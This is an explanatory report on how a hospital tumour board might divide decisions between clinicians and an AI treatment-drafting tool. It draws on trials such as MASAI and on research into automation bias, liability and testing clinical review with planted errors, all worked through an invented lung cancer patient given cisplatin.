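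Concordance is still useful for monitoring, because the hospital can calculate it every week at almost no cost. If the invented tool normally agrees with the board in 82% of cases, but agrees in only 70 of the first 100 after a software update, the probability of a fall that large by chance is less than 1%. The hospital should stop using the new version and have specialists read the 30 disagreements to find out whether the update made the tool worse or the board changed its practice in the same month.

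## Dividing decisions between clinicians and the system

A tool that passes its acceptance test will still produce some wrong drafts, so the hospital also has to decide which drafts a clinician sees and when. For example, the tool might draft radiotherapy with cisplatin for a 70-year-old man whose lung cancer has reached lymph nodes in his chest. If his kidneys filter about 40 millilitres of blood a minute, less than half the normal rate, many oncologists would avoid cisplatin and use carboplatin, a related drug that is less harmful to the kidneys.

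His case comes in two versions. In the first, the kidney result is in the hospital's record, but the tool overlooked it. In the second, the result is in a letter from his family doctor that never reached the record.

### A clinician approves every draft

In the most common arrangement, the tool reads the record and drafts a recommendation, and a clinician accepts it or replaces it. Article 14 and the FDA's condition of independent review are both written for something like this. In the invented case, the reviewer sees cisplatin, looks for the kidney result and changes the drug. That takes seconds if the draft shows the result beside the drug, and longer if she has to open the blood tests. If the result is in the missing letter, she will catch the error only if she notices that no result is there.

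Approval works best against errors that a reader can see in the draft or check quickly in the record, and less well against omissions. At five minutes per draft, one specialist would spend about 83 hours a year on the invented board's 1,000 cases. Approval suits a small number of high-stakes outputs whose basis is short enough to check.

Researchers in Bradford and York compared it with other arrangements in the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), 21 clinicians held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The AI tool they used appeared to work, but the researchers had written its output in advance and made some of its advice conflict with clinical guidance. Each clinician tried three of six arrangements, one of which had no AI.

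Several clinicians said they lost confidence when they disagreed with the tool. The tool advised one clinician to recommend a vaginal birth, against clinical guidance, and the clinician said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." In the most automated arrangement, the AI had already agreed on a plan with the patient, and the clinician could sign it off or call the patient in. Every clinician called the patient in, so any time the AI's conversation might have saved was lost.

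### The clinician decides first

The board can instead record its own plan before it opens the tool's draft. If the two agree, the board moves on. Otherwise, it looks for the reason they differ. In the invented case, an oncologist who knows about the patient's kidney problems writes down carboplatin. The tool recommends cisplatin, so the board checks the blood result and keeps its own plan.

This order prevents the draft from influencing the board's first judgement, and it lets the tool catch the board's mistakes as well, as happened once at the German head and neck board. But agreement between the board and the tool is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. In the second version of the case, neither has the kidney result, so both may recommend cisplatin.

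Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, object that deciding first helps only when the clinician and the tool agree. When they disagree, the clinician still has to choose between her own judgement and advice she may be unable to inspect. That is true, but deciding first gives her a plan of her own to defend and shows the board which cases need more time. If the tool and the board disagreed in 18% of cases, spending three extra minutes on each would add nine hours a year.

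The board would still hold all 75 hours of its discussions, so this arrangement can't relieve a shortage of meeting time. It suits a trial period, when the hospital needs to learn how the tool's errors differ from its own, and borderline cases where a second opinion is worth the extra minutes.

### The system sorts the cases

Sorting cases saves more meeting time than any other arrangement. The tool separates cases it can handle with little review from those that clinicians must assess in full, as the SA-ROC method does with its two cut-offs. Tool A, which the invented hospital chose to test, marks 505 of 1,000 cases a year for a standard plan. If each case takes four and a half minutes to discuss, leaving those cases off the agenda would free about 38 hours of meetings a year.

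Because the tool has overlooked the invented patient's poor kidney function, his case looks routine and may go to a standard plan that includes cisplatin, which would be dangerous for him. Under the hospital's acceptance criterion, every patient with poor kidney function goes to full discussion. A separate program could enforce this rule by checking laboratory results. It would catch the first version of his case but not the second, in which the laboratory system has no result to check.

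### MASAI: one reader or two

The strongest clinical evidence for sorting by risk comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

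The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the software sent too many women with cancer to a single reader who missed it, this rate should rise. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. Given the rate they observed without AI, that would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

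| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), gives the ratio of the two interval cancer rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed the test because the upper end is below 1.20. AusDoc's headline overstates this result. The confidence interval ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

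The rise in sensitivity is better supported, since a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031). The sensitivity percentages and interval cancer rates together imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might therefore have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. The number of interval cancers isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

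Gommers and colleagues also report that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload. As a rough estimate, if one mammogram in ten scored 10, the sorting rule would reduce the number of readings for every 100 women from 200 to 110, or by 45%.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is good evidence for dropping the second reader for most women, but it did not test dropping the first. The AI both sorted the mammograms and marked the images, and the results don't separate the effects of the two.

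### From mammograms to treatment drafts

The hypothetical board could copy MASAI's design by having one specialist check each of tool A's 505 standard plans while the full board discusses the other 495 cases. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 42 hours a year. If a dozen people attend the meetings, the shorter agenda would save them about 450 hours in total. The time saved is attractive, but there are several reasons to doubt that MASAI's result would carry over.

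More than 99 in 100 women in the trial did not have cancer, so a single reader who cleared a mammogram was very likely to be right. Everyone on the invented board's list has cancer, and 1 in 10 needs a full discussion. A radiologist reading alone also sees the whole mammogram and can spot a tumour in an image that the software scored 3. But the specialist who checks a standard plan may have only a summary that omits the same fact the tool missed.

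Screening decisions are also easier to check than tumour board decisions. Many missed cancers become apparent within a couple of years, so the MASAI trial could count them. A tumour board's recommendation can't be checked this way, because nobody learns how the patient would have fared on another plan, and several plans may have been acceptable.

Finally, the software in MASAI gave each image a risk score, to which the researchers could apply a cut-off. A language model that drafts treatment plans has no such score unless someone builds and tests one, and its answers can change from one run to the next, as ChatGPT-5's did in the gynaecological cancer study. A hospital that wants to sort treatment drafts can use MASAI's random allocation and preset margin, but it will have to produce its own results.

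### Facts without a recommendation

The tool can also gather the relevant facts and leave the plan to the board. For the invented patient, one line would read "kidney filtration 40 ml/min", with the date of the test. Board members couldn't accept a draft containing cisplatin out of habit, because they wouldn't see one. In the second version of the case, the line would read "not found", and a board member could ask for a test.

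Limiting the tool to listing facts stops a bad recommendation from influencing the board, but the facts can still be missing or incorrect. For example, a summary that leaves out an old liver scan can mislead a surgeon. The board also loses a possible check on its own knowledge, since the tool will not suggest a new drug that every member has forgotten.

The clinicians in Shared CAIRE generally preferred this arrangement. They liked having risk figures available, but found the tool's recommendations too black and white for complicated patients, especially when the recommendations didn't reflect what the patient wanted. One obstetrician noted that the tool didn't account for a woman's traumatic previous birth.

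A preference for one arrangement is weaker evidence than a count of mistakes, and the project did not report mistakes for each arrangement. Independent clinicians who reviewed transcripts rated 90% of the consultations as at least acceptable, but that figure covers all six arrangements together. Giving doctors facts without recommendations also may not remove the pressure to agree with the tool. One doctor who described an "unpleasant" disagreement with it was using the version without recommendations, according to the project's label.

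The board would still discuss all 1,000 cases, so any time saved would come from preparation. If gathering the facts by hand took ten minutes per case and checking the tool's list took three, the hospital would save about 117 hours a year. This arrangement suits cases where the choice depends on the patient's wishes or on a judgement between reasonable options. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals not to turn such a tool into a recommender by accident. If the tool reports the stage and a local protocol prescribes cisplatin for that stage, the board has in effect received a recommendation.

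### No draft until the data are complete

The rule suggested earlier for cisplatin, that the tool drafts nothing until it has found a recent kidney result, could extend to the key facts for every treatment. In the second version of the invented case, the tool would then request the blood test instead of producing a draft. In the first version, the result exists, so the tool also needs a rule that rejects cisplatin when kidney function is below a set level.

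Such rules stop only errors that someone has foreseen and can express as a condition. A draft based on another patient's kidney result would still get through because it would look complete. If the tool withheld 150 drafts a year and a coordinator spent ten minutes tracking down each missing result, the work would take 25 hours a year, and some patients might wait another week. The extra work and delay are justified when one missing fact could make a treatment dangerous.

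It also conflicts with the invented hospital's acceptance criterion, under which a tool fails if it produces no draft in more than 5% of cases. The hospital wrote that criterion to catch technical breakdowns. If deliberate refusals also counted toward the 5%, the cautious tool would fail, and the manufacturer would have a reason to let its software draft from incomplete records. The hospital should count breakdowns and refusals separately and set a different limit for each.

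TumorBoard, a prototype for brain tumours, combines withholding with more graded responses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, a paper from August 2026, describe a group of AI agents with separate jobs, such as comparing scans, interpreting genetic findings and retrieving guidelines. Each agent submits short claims linked to evidence, and another agent, the critic, looks for contradictions. A component called the safety governor then checks each recommendation. For a treatment, it requires support from a current guideline, a plan for monitoring the patient and every fact that the recommendation depends on. It assigns one of four release states:

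| Release state | Meaning | How it might apply to cisplatin for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The recommendation passes the checks | A recent test shows normal kidney function |
| Qualified | The system releases it with a reservation, because some lower-risk uncertainty remains | Kidney function is normal, but two notes disagree about mild hearing loss |
| Deferred | The system holds it back, for example because a necessary fact is missing | There is no kidney result |
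| Blocked | It fails a check and the risk is high | A recent test shows poor kidney function |

A final agent, the chair, writes the summary for clinicians and cannot override a block. The states give the reader more information than a plain draft would, because she knows to find a result when she sees "deferred" and to choose another drug when she sees "blocked".

The researchers tested the system on 360 cases, some built from public data and others written by experts. It made harmful recommendations in 3.9% of them. When the researchers removed a decisive finding from the evidence, much as in the second version of the invented case, the system deferred in 84.2% of cases and made harmful recommendations in 5.8%. If the 5.8% rate applied to 150 patients a year with incomplete records, about nine would still get a harmful recommendation.

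The benefit of the safety governor is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Liu and colleagues report that it reduced harmful recommendations by 7.8 percentage points, from 11.7% to 3.9%, while needless deferrals rose by 4.3 points. But another table in the paper gives a harm rate of 6.8% for a version that supposedly lacks only the governor, which would make the reduction 2.9 points. If the smaller figure is right, the governor adds needless deferrals more often than it prevents harmful recommendations.

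No clinicians used TumorBoard with patients, and the test did not include a real tumour board. The authors' affiliations are in computer engineering and vehicle research, and the paper does not name the experts who wrote and judged the cases. The four states are a useful design for a hospital to request from a manufacturer, but there is still little evidence that they make treatment safer.

### Clinicians check a sample afterwards

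In the last arrangement, the tool's plans go ahead and clinicians review some of them later. Review comes too late to protect the hypothetical patient, who may have had his first dose of cisplatin before anyone opens his file, but it can protect later patients.

Reviewing a random sample of drafts is a good way to find common, repeated errors but a poor way to find rare, severe ones. If clinicians review 100 of the year's 1,000 drafts at five minutes each, the work takes about eight hours. The tool makes the cisplatin error five times a year, so a random sample of that size has a 41% chance of including at least one case. The outdated guideline affects 30 drafts, which raises the chance to 96%.

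A targeted audit works better if the hospital knows what to look for. If 60 patients a year were due to receive cisplatin, a pharmacist could check all 60 plans against the patients' kidney results in a total of five hours. She would find all the errors of the first kind, and if she checked each plan before the first dose, she would also prevent the harm.

Checking afterwards is acceptable as the only safeguard when mistakes are mild and reversible, such as putting a summary in an awkward order. Treatment plans need other safeguards too, and checking afterwards can show whether those still work. In September 2026, an independent commission on the regulation of AI in British healthcare recommended monitoring AI devices continuously while they are in use. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026), the commission also proposed staged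 authorisation, with close supervision of a new model until it has proved safe in practice. The government has not yet responded.

A hospital could apply the same idea without waiting for the law. The hypothetical board might decide first for three months, then require its approval for every draft, and let the tool sort cases only after the tool had met the acceptance criterion. The board could keep the kidney rule and the pharmacist's check throughout.

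### Who answers for the cisplatin

Suppose all of this fails, and the patient receives cisplatin and needs dialysis. One view is that the consultant who signed the plan must answer for it, because she had the authority to change it. The patient can question her, and a professional regulator can stop her from practising, but neither can do the same to software. Knowing that she will have to explain her decision also gives her a strong reason to read the draft carefully. NHS England takes this position in guidance that requires a health professional to make the final decision.

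The clinicians in Shared CAIRE all expected to carry this responsibility, saying that the clinician would be liable if a patient came to harm. One explained that "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make". Doctors elsewhere seem less certain. Lawton and colleagues cite a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, in which only 30% clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made with AI.

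Those who defend clinicians' liability can also argue that the individual rarely pays, because the hospital is legally responsible for its employees' negligence. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* replies that a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and personal life even when her employer pays, and that a developer that never pays has no financial reason to improve its software beyond what it needs to make a profit.

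The Shared CAIRE team makes a broader objection. It fears that clinicians will become "liability sinks", drawing blame away from the companies and managers who designed, bought and installed the tool. The consultant is the easiest person to sue, even though she did not choose the tool's training data and can't see how it reached its answer.

Lawton and colleagues explain why a patient in England may find it easier to sue the consultant than the manufacturer. To sue the consultant for negligence, the patient has to show that the consultant's care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the injury. Courts are used to deciding such claims. To sue the manufacturer under product liability law, the patient has to identify and prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to interpret. The relevant act, from 1987, appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware.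 It also judges defects at the time of supply, so a faulty later update may not count. The consultant could ask the manufacturer to contribute to the damages, but she would face the same problem of proof, and the contract may rule out a contribution.

Liability can also distort clinicians' decisions. If a patient is harmed, a clinician who rejected the tool's advice will have to explain why to a lawyer, while one who followed it can point to the recommendation. Lawton and colleagues cite research in which jurors thought it more reasonable for doctors to accept AI advice than to reject it, even when the advice was unusual. They use the term "algorithmic deference" for following advice against one's own judgement, perhaps for legal protection. Unlike in automation bias, the clinician has noticed the problem but follows the advice anyway. Holding clinicians responsible to make them more careful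 could therefore discourage them from objecting.

The two sides are partly arguing about different errors. In the first version of the invented case, the consultant could have found the kidney result, and checking it before cisplatin is ordinary good practice. It seems fair to hold her responsible for missing it. In the second version, the hospital's system never received the letter, although she could still have asked why there was no result. If the tool had used an outdated guideline without showing its date, most of the fault would lie with whoever failed to update it. Holding her solely responsible in all three situations would assume she had equal control over each.

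### Remedies and replies

Shared CAIRE's most immediate proposal is that hospitals should use only tools that provide information, not recommendations, until product liability law changes. The team does not claim that recommendations will never be useful. The obvious objections are that patients would lose the benefit of good recommendations in the meantime, and that incorrect information can also lead to harm and lawsuits. For a tumour board, the case for the restriction is strongest where treatment is a matter of judgement, and weakest where a tool might catch a simple omission, such as a missing EGFR test.

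The reform would share liability among clinicians and the companies that develop and supply the tools. The European Union adopted a new product liability directive in 2024, partly to deal with software, but it does not apply in Britain. Shared liability would give manufacturers a reason to prevent the errors that only they can prevent. It would help less when a draft was defensible but second-best, because a patient might struggle to show that it was defective.

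Hospitals can act sooner through their contracts. Lawton and colleagues advise them to avoid tools that make recommendations unless product liability covers the harm or the company agrees to share the loss. A small company might be unable to pay its share, and a large one might raise its price. The clause also applies only after harm has occurred, when the consultant may already be under investigation.

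Another proposal, which Lawton and colleagues attribute to the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham, is an insurance scheme that pools risk between clinicians and developers. Patients could then receive compensation without a long dispute over who was at fault. But pooling can weaken the incentive to be careful unless companies with worse safety records pay higher premiums. Clinicians would also still be checking advice that they cannot inspect.

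The team also wants companies to train clinicians in a tool's purpose, the patients it was tested on and its decision thresholds, and wants hospitals to give staff protected time for this training. Training could increase clinicians' legal liability, however, because a lawyer could argue that a consultant who had attended a course on the tool's weaknesses should have recognised one. For that reason, the team asks regulators and hospitals to state in writing that clinicians need not defer to a tool when they disagree with it.

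British opinion seems to favour reform, though nobody has settled what the reform should be. The commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group considered the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been more dissatisfied than most. The commission's final report recognised the danger of liability sinks. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed this in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. She agreed that health professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage, but was disappointed by the lack of specific recommendations.

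The hypothetical hospital could apply that principle before the law changes by recording in its hazard log who is responsible for each safeguard. The consultant would be responsible for approving cisplatin when the draft showed a poor kidney result beside it. The manufacturer would be responsible for an expired guideline, and the hospital for outside letters that never reach the record or for meetings too short to read the drafts. The log would not bind a court, but it would show which hazards the hospital had assigned to the consultant and whether it had given her the information and time to control them.

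## Testing whether clinical review catches errors

Suppose that 40 of the invented lung cancer board's 1,000 drafts a year are seriously wrong, four times the limit in the hospital's acceptance criterion. If reviewers catch 70% of them, 12 get through. But if reviewers also turn 2% of the 960 sound drafts into seriously wrong plans, they add about 19 errors, for a total of about 31 wrong plans instead of 40. If they catch only 40% of the wrong drafts, 24 get through and the total is about 43, more than with no review.

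At that 2% rate, review reduces the number of errors only if it catches more than 48% of the wrong drafts. This is harder with a better tool. If only 10 drafts were wrong, reviewers would still spoil about 20 sound ones, so even if they caught all 10, there would be more wrong plans than before review. The hospital therefore needs to know how many wrong drafts its clinicians catch and how many sound ones they spoil, neither of which it can learn by testing the tool alone.

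### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and tissue images

Most evidence on automation bias comes from experiments in which researchers give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested rating, and made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Long experience was only a partial defence, as very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because right suggestions helped readers, so the gaps overstate the harm done by wrong ones.

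People follow bad advice from other people too. In a 2021 experiment that the same paper describes, Gaube and colleagues used only advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A board whose cases are prepared by a junior doctor already runs some of this risk, so a fair test would compare the invented tool with how the board works now.

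Before a laboratory tests a tissue sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what share of its cells are tumour cells, because a sample with too few can give a false negative. This estimate matters for lung cancer. In a more recent experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make it for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. The experts did better overall with AI. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they had been right alone and switched to a wrong estimate after seeing wrong AI advice. The 560 include assessments where the advice was good, so the experts gave in to wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it.

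Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure did not make the experts defer to the AI more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and more so when they were hurried. A hypothetical board that spends four and a half minutes on each case would be closer to the time-limited condition.

A randomised trial of software for reading lung tissue is more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 were right where the unaided reading was wrong, and 32 were wrong where the unaided reading was right. Only 12 of those 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the software's mistake. However,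 the software was wrong in just 120 readings, so the pathologists had few of its errors to catch, and the trial is better evidence of the software's accuracy than of their vigilance.

Cancer clinicians have noticed the problem in their own work. Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed 18 professionals involved in cancer care and one developer of medical AI for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. Participants largely welcomed the tools, but over-reliance and less critical review of results also came up in the interviews.

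### Language models that cite their sources

Treatment drafts are text, often with references to guidelines, and a reader may judge text differently from a number beside an image. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. In it, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin diseases, including cancers. They first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

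With the software's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's counts also show how the physicians performed as reviewers. The software was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, about 34%. Of the 644 decisions where the software was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67, about 10%. Together, the physicians and software produced 128 wrong answers, compared with 215 for the physicians alone and 92 for the software alone.

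Software has an advantage on examination questions because each question supplies all the information needed and has only one correct answer. The physicians' low rate of catching errors may therefore not apply to a tumour board, but the experiment shows that doctors can benefit greatly from a tool and still be poor at checking it.

When physicians had been right and the software wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the software's answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and the questions where wrong answers had plausible support may have been harder. But the difference is large, and a wrong treatment draft will often cite a real guideline that applies to a slightly different patient.

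Randomised trials of language models have measured diagnosis more often than treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but that doctors working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

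Most of these trials used written cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments by comparing the style and content of notes from doctors who had its help and doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, which is useful evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic. The comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught, because a doctor can miss an error without copying any text.

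### Good and bad predictions for nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods ran one of the largest experiments on this question in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each would need emergency care. Some cases came with no AI help, some with a predicted percentage risk, some with notes on the relevant data, and some with both.

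Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most misleading, performance fell by more than 100%. These percentages are changes in a score based on the concern ratings, not the share of patients the participants misjudged. The notes had little effect, even when they contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a red bar, "swept everything else away".

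Almost all the participants were students, and the task was monitoring, not cancer treatment. The design is still a good model for a hospital because the researchers deliberately included cases where the software performed badly. In Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they propose that, at a minimum, an organisation should test people and AI together and cover the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. If the invented hospital tested its board only on typical drafts, 96 in 100 would be sound, and the hospital would learn almost nothing about how members respond to the other four.

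### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

Clinicians may also become worse at working without AI after relying on it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics began routinely using software that marks suspected growths on the screen, the share of examinations done without it that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

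The study compared examinations before and after the software arrived and did not assign them at random. The patients may have changed between the two periods, or doctors may have become busier. Doctors may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient, so the unassisted examinations would have had a different mix of patients. Sánchez classifies such results as a signal that needs further testing, not a demonstrated effect.

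In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure did not differ significantly from the first. Among experienced doctors, the shares in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

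The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in the 2025 study is equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.73, where 1 means no change. In the Norwegian trial, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones. Both intervals lie above 0.73, so a loss that large is hard to reconcile with the trial's results. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trial did not count the smallest polyps, where an earlier randomised trial had found much of the software's benefit.

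Neither study shows whether oncologists who rely on treatment drafts forget how to plan treatment. A tumour board may be more likely to lose skill in preparing cases. For example, a junior doctor who has never assembled a case from the raw record may not know where an old liver scan is usually filed.

### Measures against automation bias

Asking clinicians to record their own view before seeing the AI's gives the hospital a record of who changed their mind, but the evidence that it protects patients is weaker. Every physician in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer. Everett and colleagues found that AI helped whether physicians saw its answer before or after giving their own. A board should record its view first mainly because this makes harmful changes visible, and it should require a stated reason for any change.

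Explanations have the most evidence against them. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect. The notes in the nursing experiment did not help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This may be because an explanation can be convincing without accurately describing how the software reached its answer. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) points out that different explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

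Showing the software's uncertainty might work better, but the studies described here barely test it. The nurses saw a percentage and mostly followed it when it was wrong. However, that percentage was the patient's predicted risk, which a reader could easily mistake for a measure of the software's reliability. For a treatment draft, a warning that names the missing fact would be harder to misread.

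In the trial that tests training most directly, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy, according to Sánchez. All of them had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For the invented board, that would mean spending an hour on the tool's past mistakes, which is likely to be more useful than a general course in AI literacy.

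Clinicians need protected time to catch errors, but it probably isn't enough. Rosbach and colleagues found that a time limit made errors larger but not more frequent, so removing the limit might make harmful changes smaller without making them rarer. Earlier research on time pressure had mixed results. A board member can't open the blood tests in the few seconds she now has, and she might not open them even with an extra minute.

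The best-supported advice may be to make checking easier, for example by showing the kidney result beside the word "cisplatin". Studies have linked automation bias to how hard it is to verify the software's output. The link is a correlation, so the hospital should test whether such a change raises the catch rate.

### Forty planted errors

None of the experiments reproduces a tumour board, where a dozen people discuss each case and one may spot what the others missed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks instead of consultations that unfold as they would in a clinic. The invented hospital would have to run its own test.

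A hospital could hold ten simulated meetings of 90 minutes, each with 20 past cases from another hospital so that no member remembers a patient. The clinical safety officer and two outside specialists would prepare the drafts and plant one serious error from the hazard log in each of four drafts per meeting, for a total of 40. At least half the errors should be omissions, such as a missing EGFR test, because omissions made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study of medical advice. The usual members would attend, using the same screens and working at the same pace as in a real meeting. They would know that some drafts were wrong, but not how many.

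A test should count an error as caught only if the final plan is safe. If a nurse questions an error but is talked out of the concern, the patient would still receive the wrong treatment.

The hospital should set the pass mark beforehand. If it requires the board to catch at least 26 of the 40, a pass gives 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above 50%, which is slightly more than the 48% needed to break even. A board with a true catch rate of 70% would pass about four times in five. The meetings would take 15 hours of each member's time, or about 180 hours in total for a dozen people.

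The simulation will probably overstate the share of errors the board catches in ordinary work. One draft in five is wrong in the simulation, compared with only one in 25 in the invented board's ordinary work, and people look harder when they expect to find errors. The hospital should therefore treat the measured catch rate as an upper estimate.

The 160 sound drafts show, less precisely, how often members introduce errors. If members spoiled three of them, the observed rate would be about 2%, but the true rate could be nearly 5%. At the higher rate, the board would add about 46 errors a year, more than the tool makes. A hospital that sees several spoiled drafts should extend the test with more sound ones.

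To find out whether the tool helps at all, the hospital also has to compare the board and the tool working together with each of them working alone. The board could decide half of the cases with drafts and half without, then swap the halves at least four weeks later, as the lung pathologists did. This doubles the meeting time. Outside specialists would then judge the plans without knowing their source, along with the tool's original drafts from before anyone planted errors. Applied to a normal year, the results might look like this:

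| Invented arrangement | Seriously wrong plans per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Board alone | 20 |
| Tool alone | 40 |
| Board reviewing drafts, catching 70% | 31 |
| Board reviewing drafts, catching 40% | 43 |

A board that catches 70% leaves nine fewer errors than the tool would alone, but eleven more than the board made before it had the tool. The hospital had earlier been willing to accept an error rate 1 percentage point higher in exchange for the time saved, which set a limit of 30 wrong plans a year, so even the more attentive board would narrowly fail. A test that compared only reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones would not have shown this failure.

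### The same override rate from two different boards

Once the tool is in use, the rate at which clinicians override it is the easiest measure to collect, because software can record every rejected or edited draft at no cost to the board. But a low rate can mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them closely.

The same number of overrides can leave very different numbers of wrong plans. Suppose the invented hospital's log shows that members changed 27 of 1,000 drafts in a year. If 10 drafts were wrong, members could have corrected seven and introduced errors into 20 sound ones, leaving about 23 wrong plans. If 40 drafts were wrong, they could have corrected eight and introduced errors into 19 sound ones, leaving about 51.

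A useful log records what the member changed, why, and how much harm the original draft could have done. The safety officer can then use the reasons to separate corrected errors from good drafts that the member made worse and from changes that reflect a patient's wishes. The log still doesn't show which accepted drafts were wrong.

To find wrong drafts that the board accepted, the hospital can have outside specialists re-review a random 100 of the accepted drafts each year. The specialists should first write their own plan from the record, without seeing the draft or the board's decision, so that they are not open to the same bias. In the worse of the two cases, the sample has about a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong draft. In the better case, the chance is about 28%. One wrong draft would not be conclusive, but three or four would be a strong reason to doubt the board's checking.

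The hospital could also add one fictional patient with a planted error to each weekly meeting. This would take under four hours of meeting time a year and test the board about 50 times in real conditions. Members would have to agree to it in advance, and the coordinator would have to remove the case before anyone booked a treatment. Members might learn to recognise the fictional patients, so the cases would need to look ordinary.

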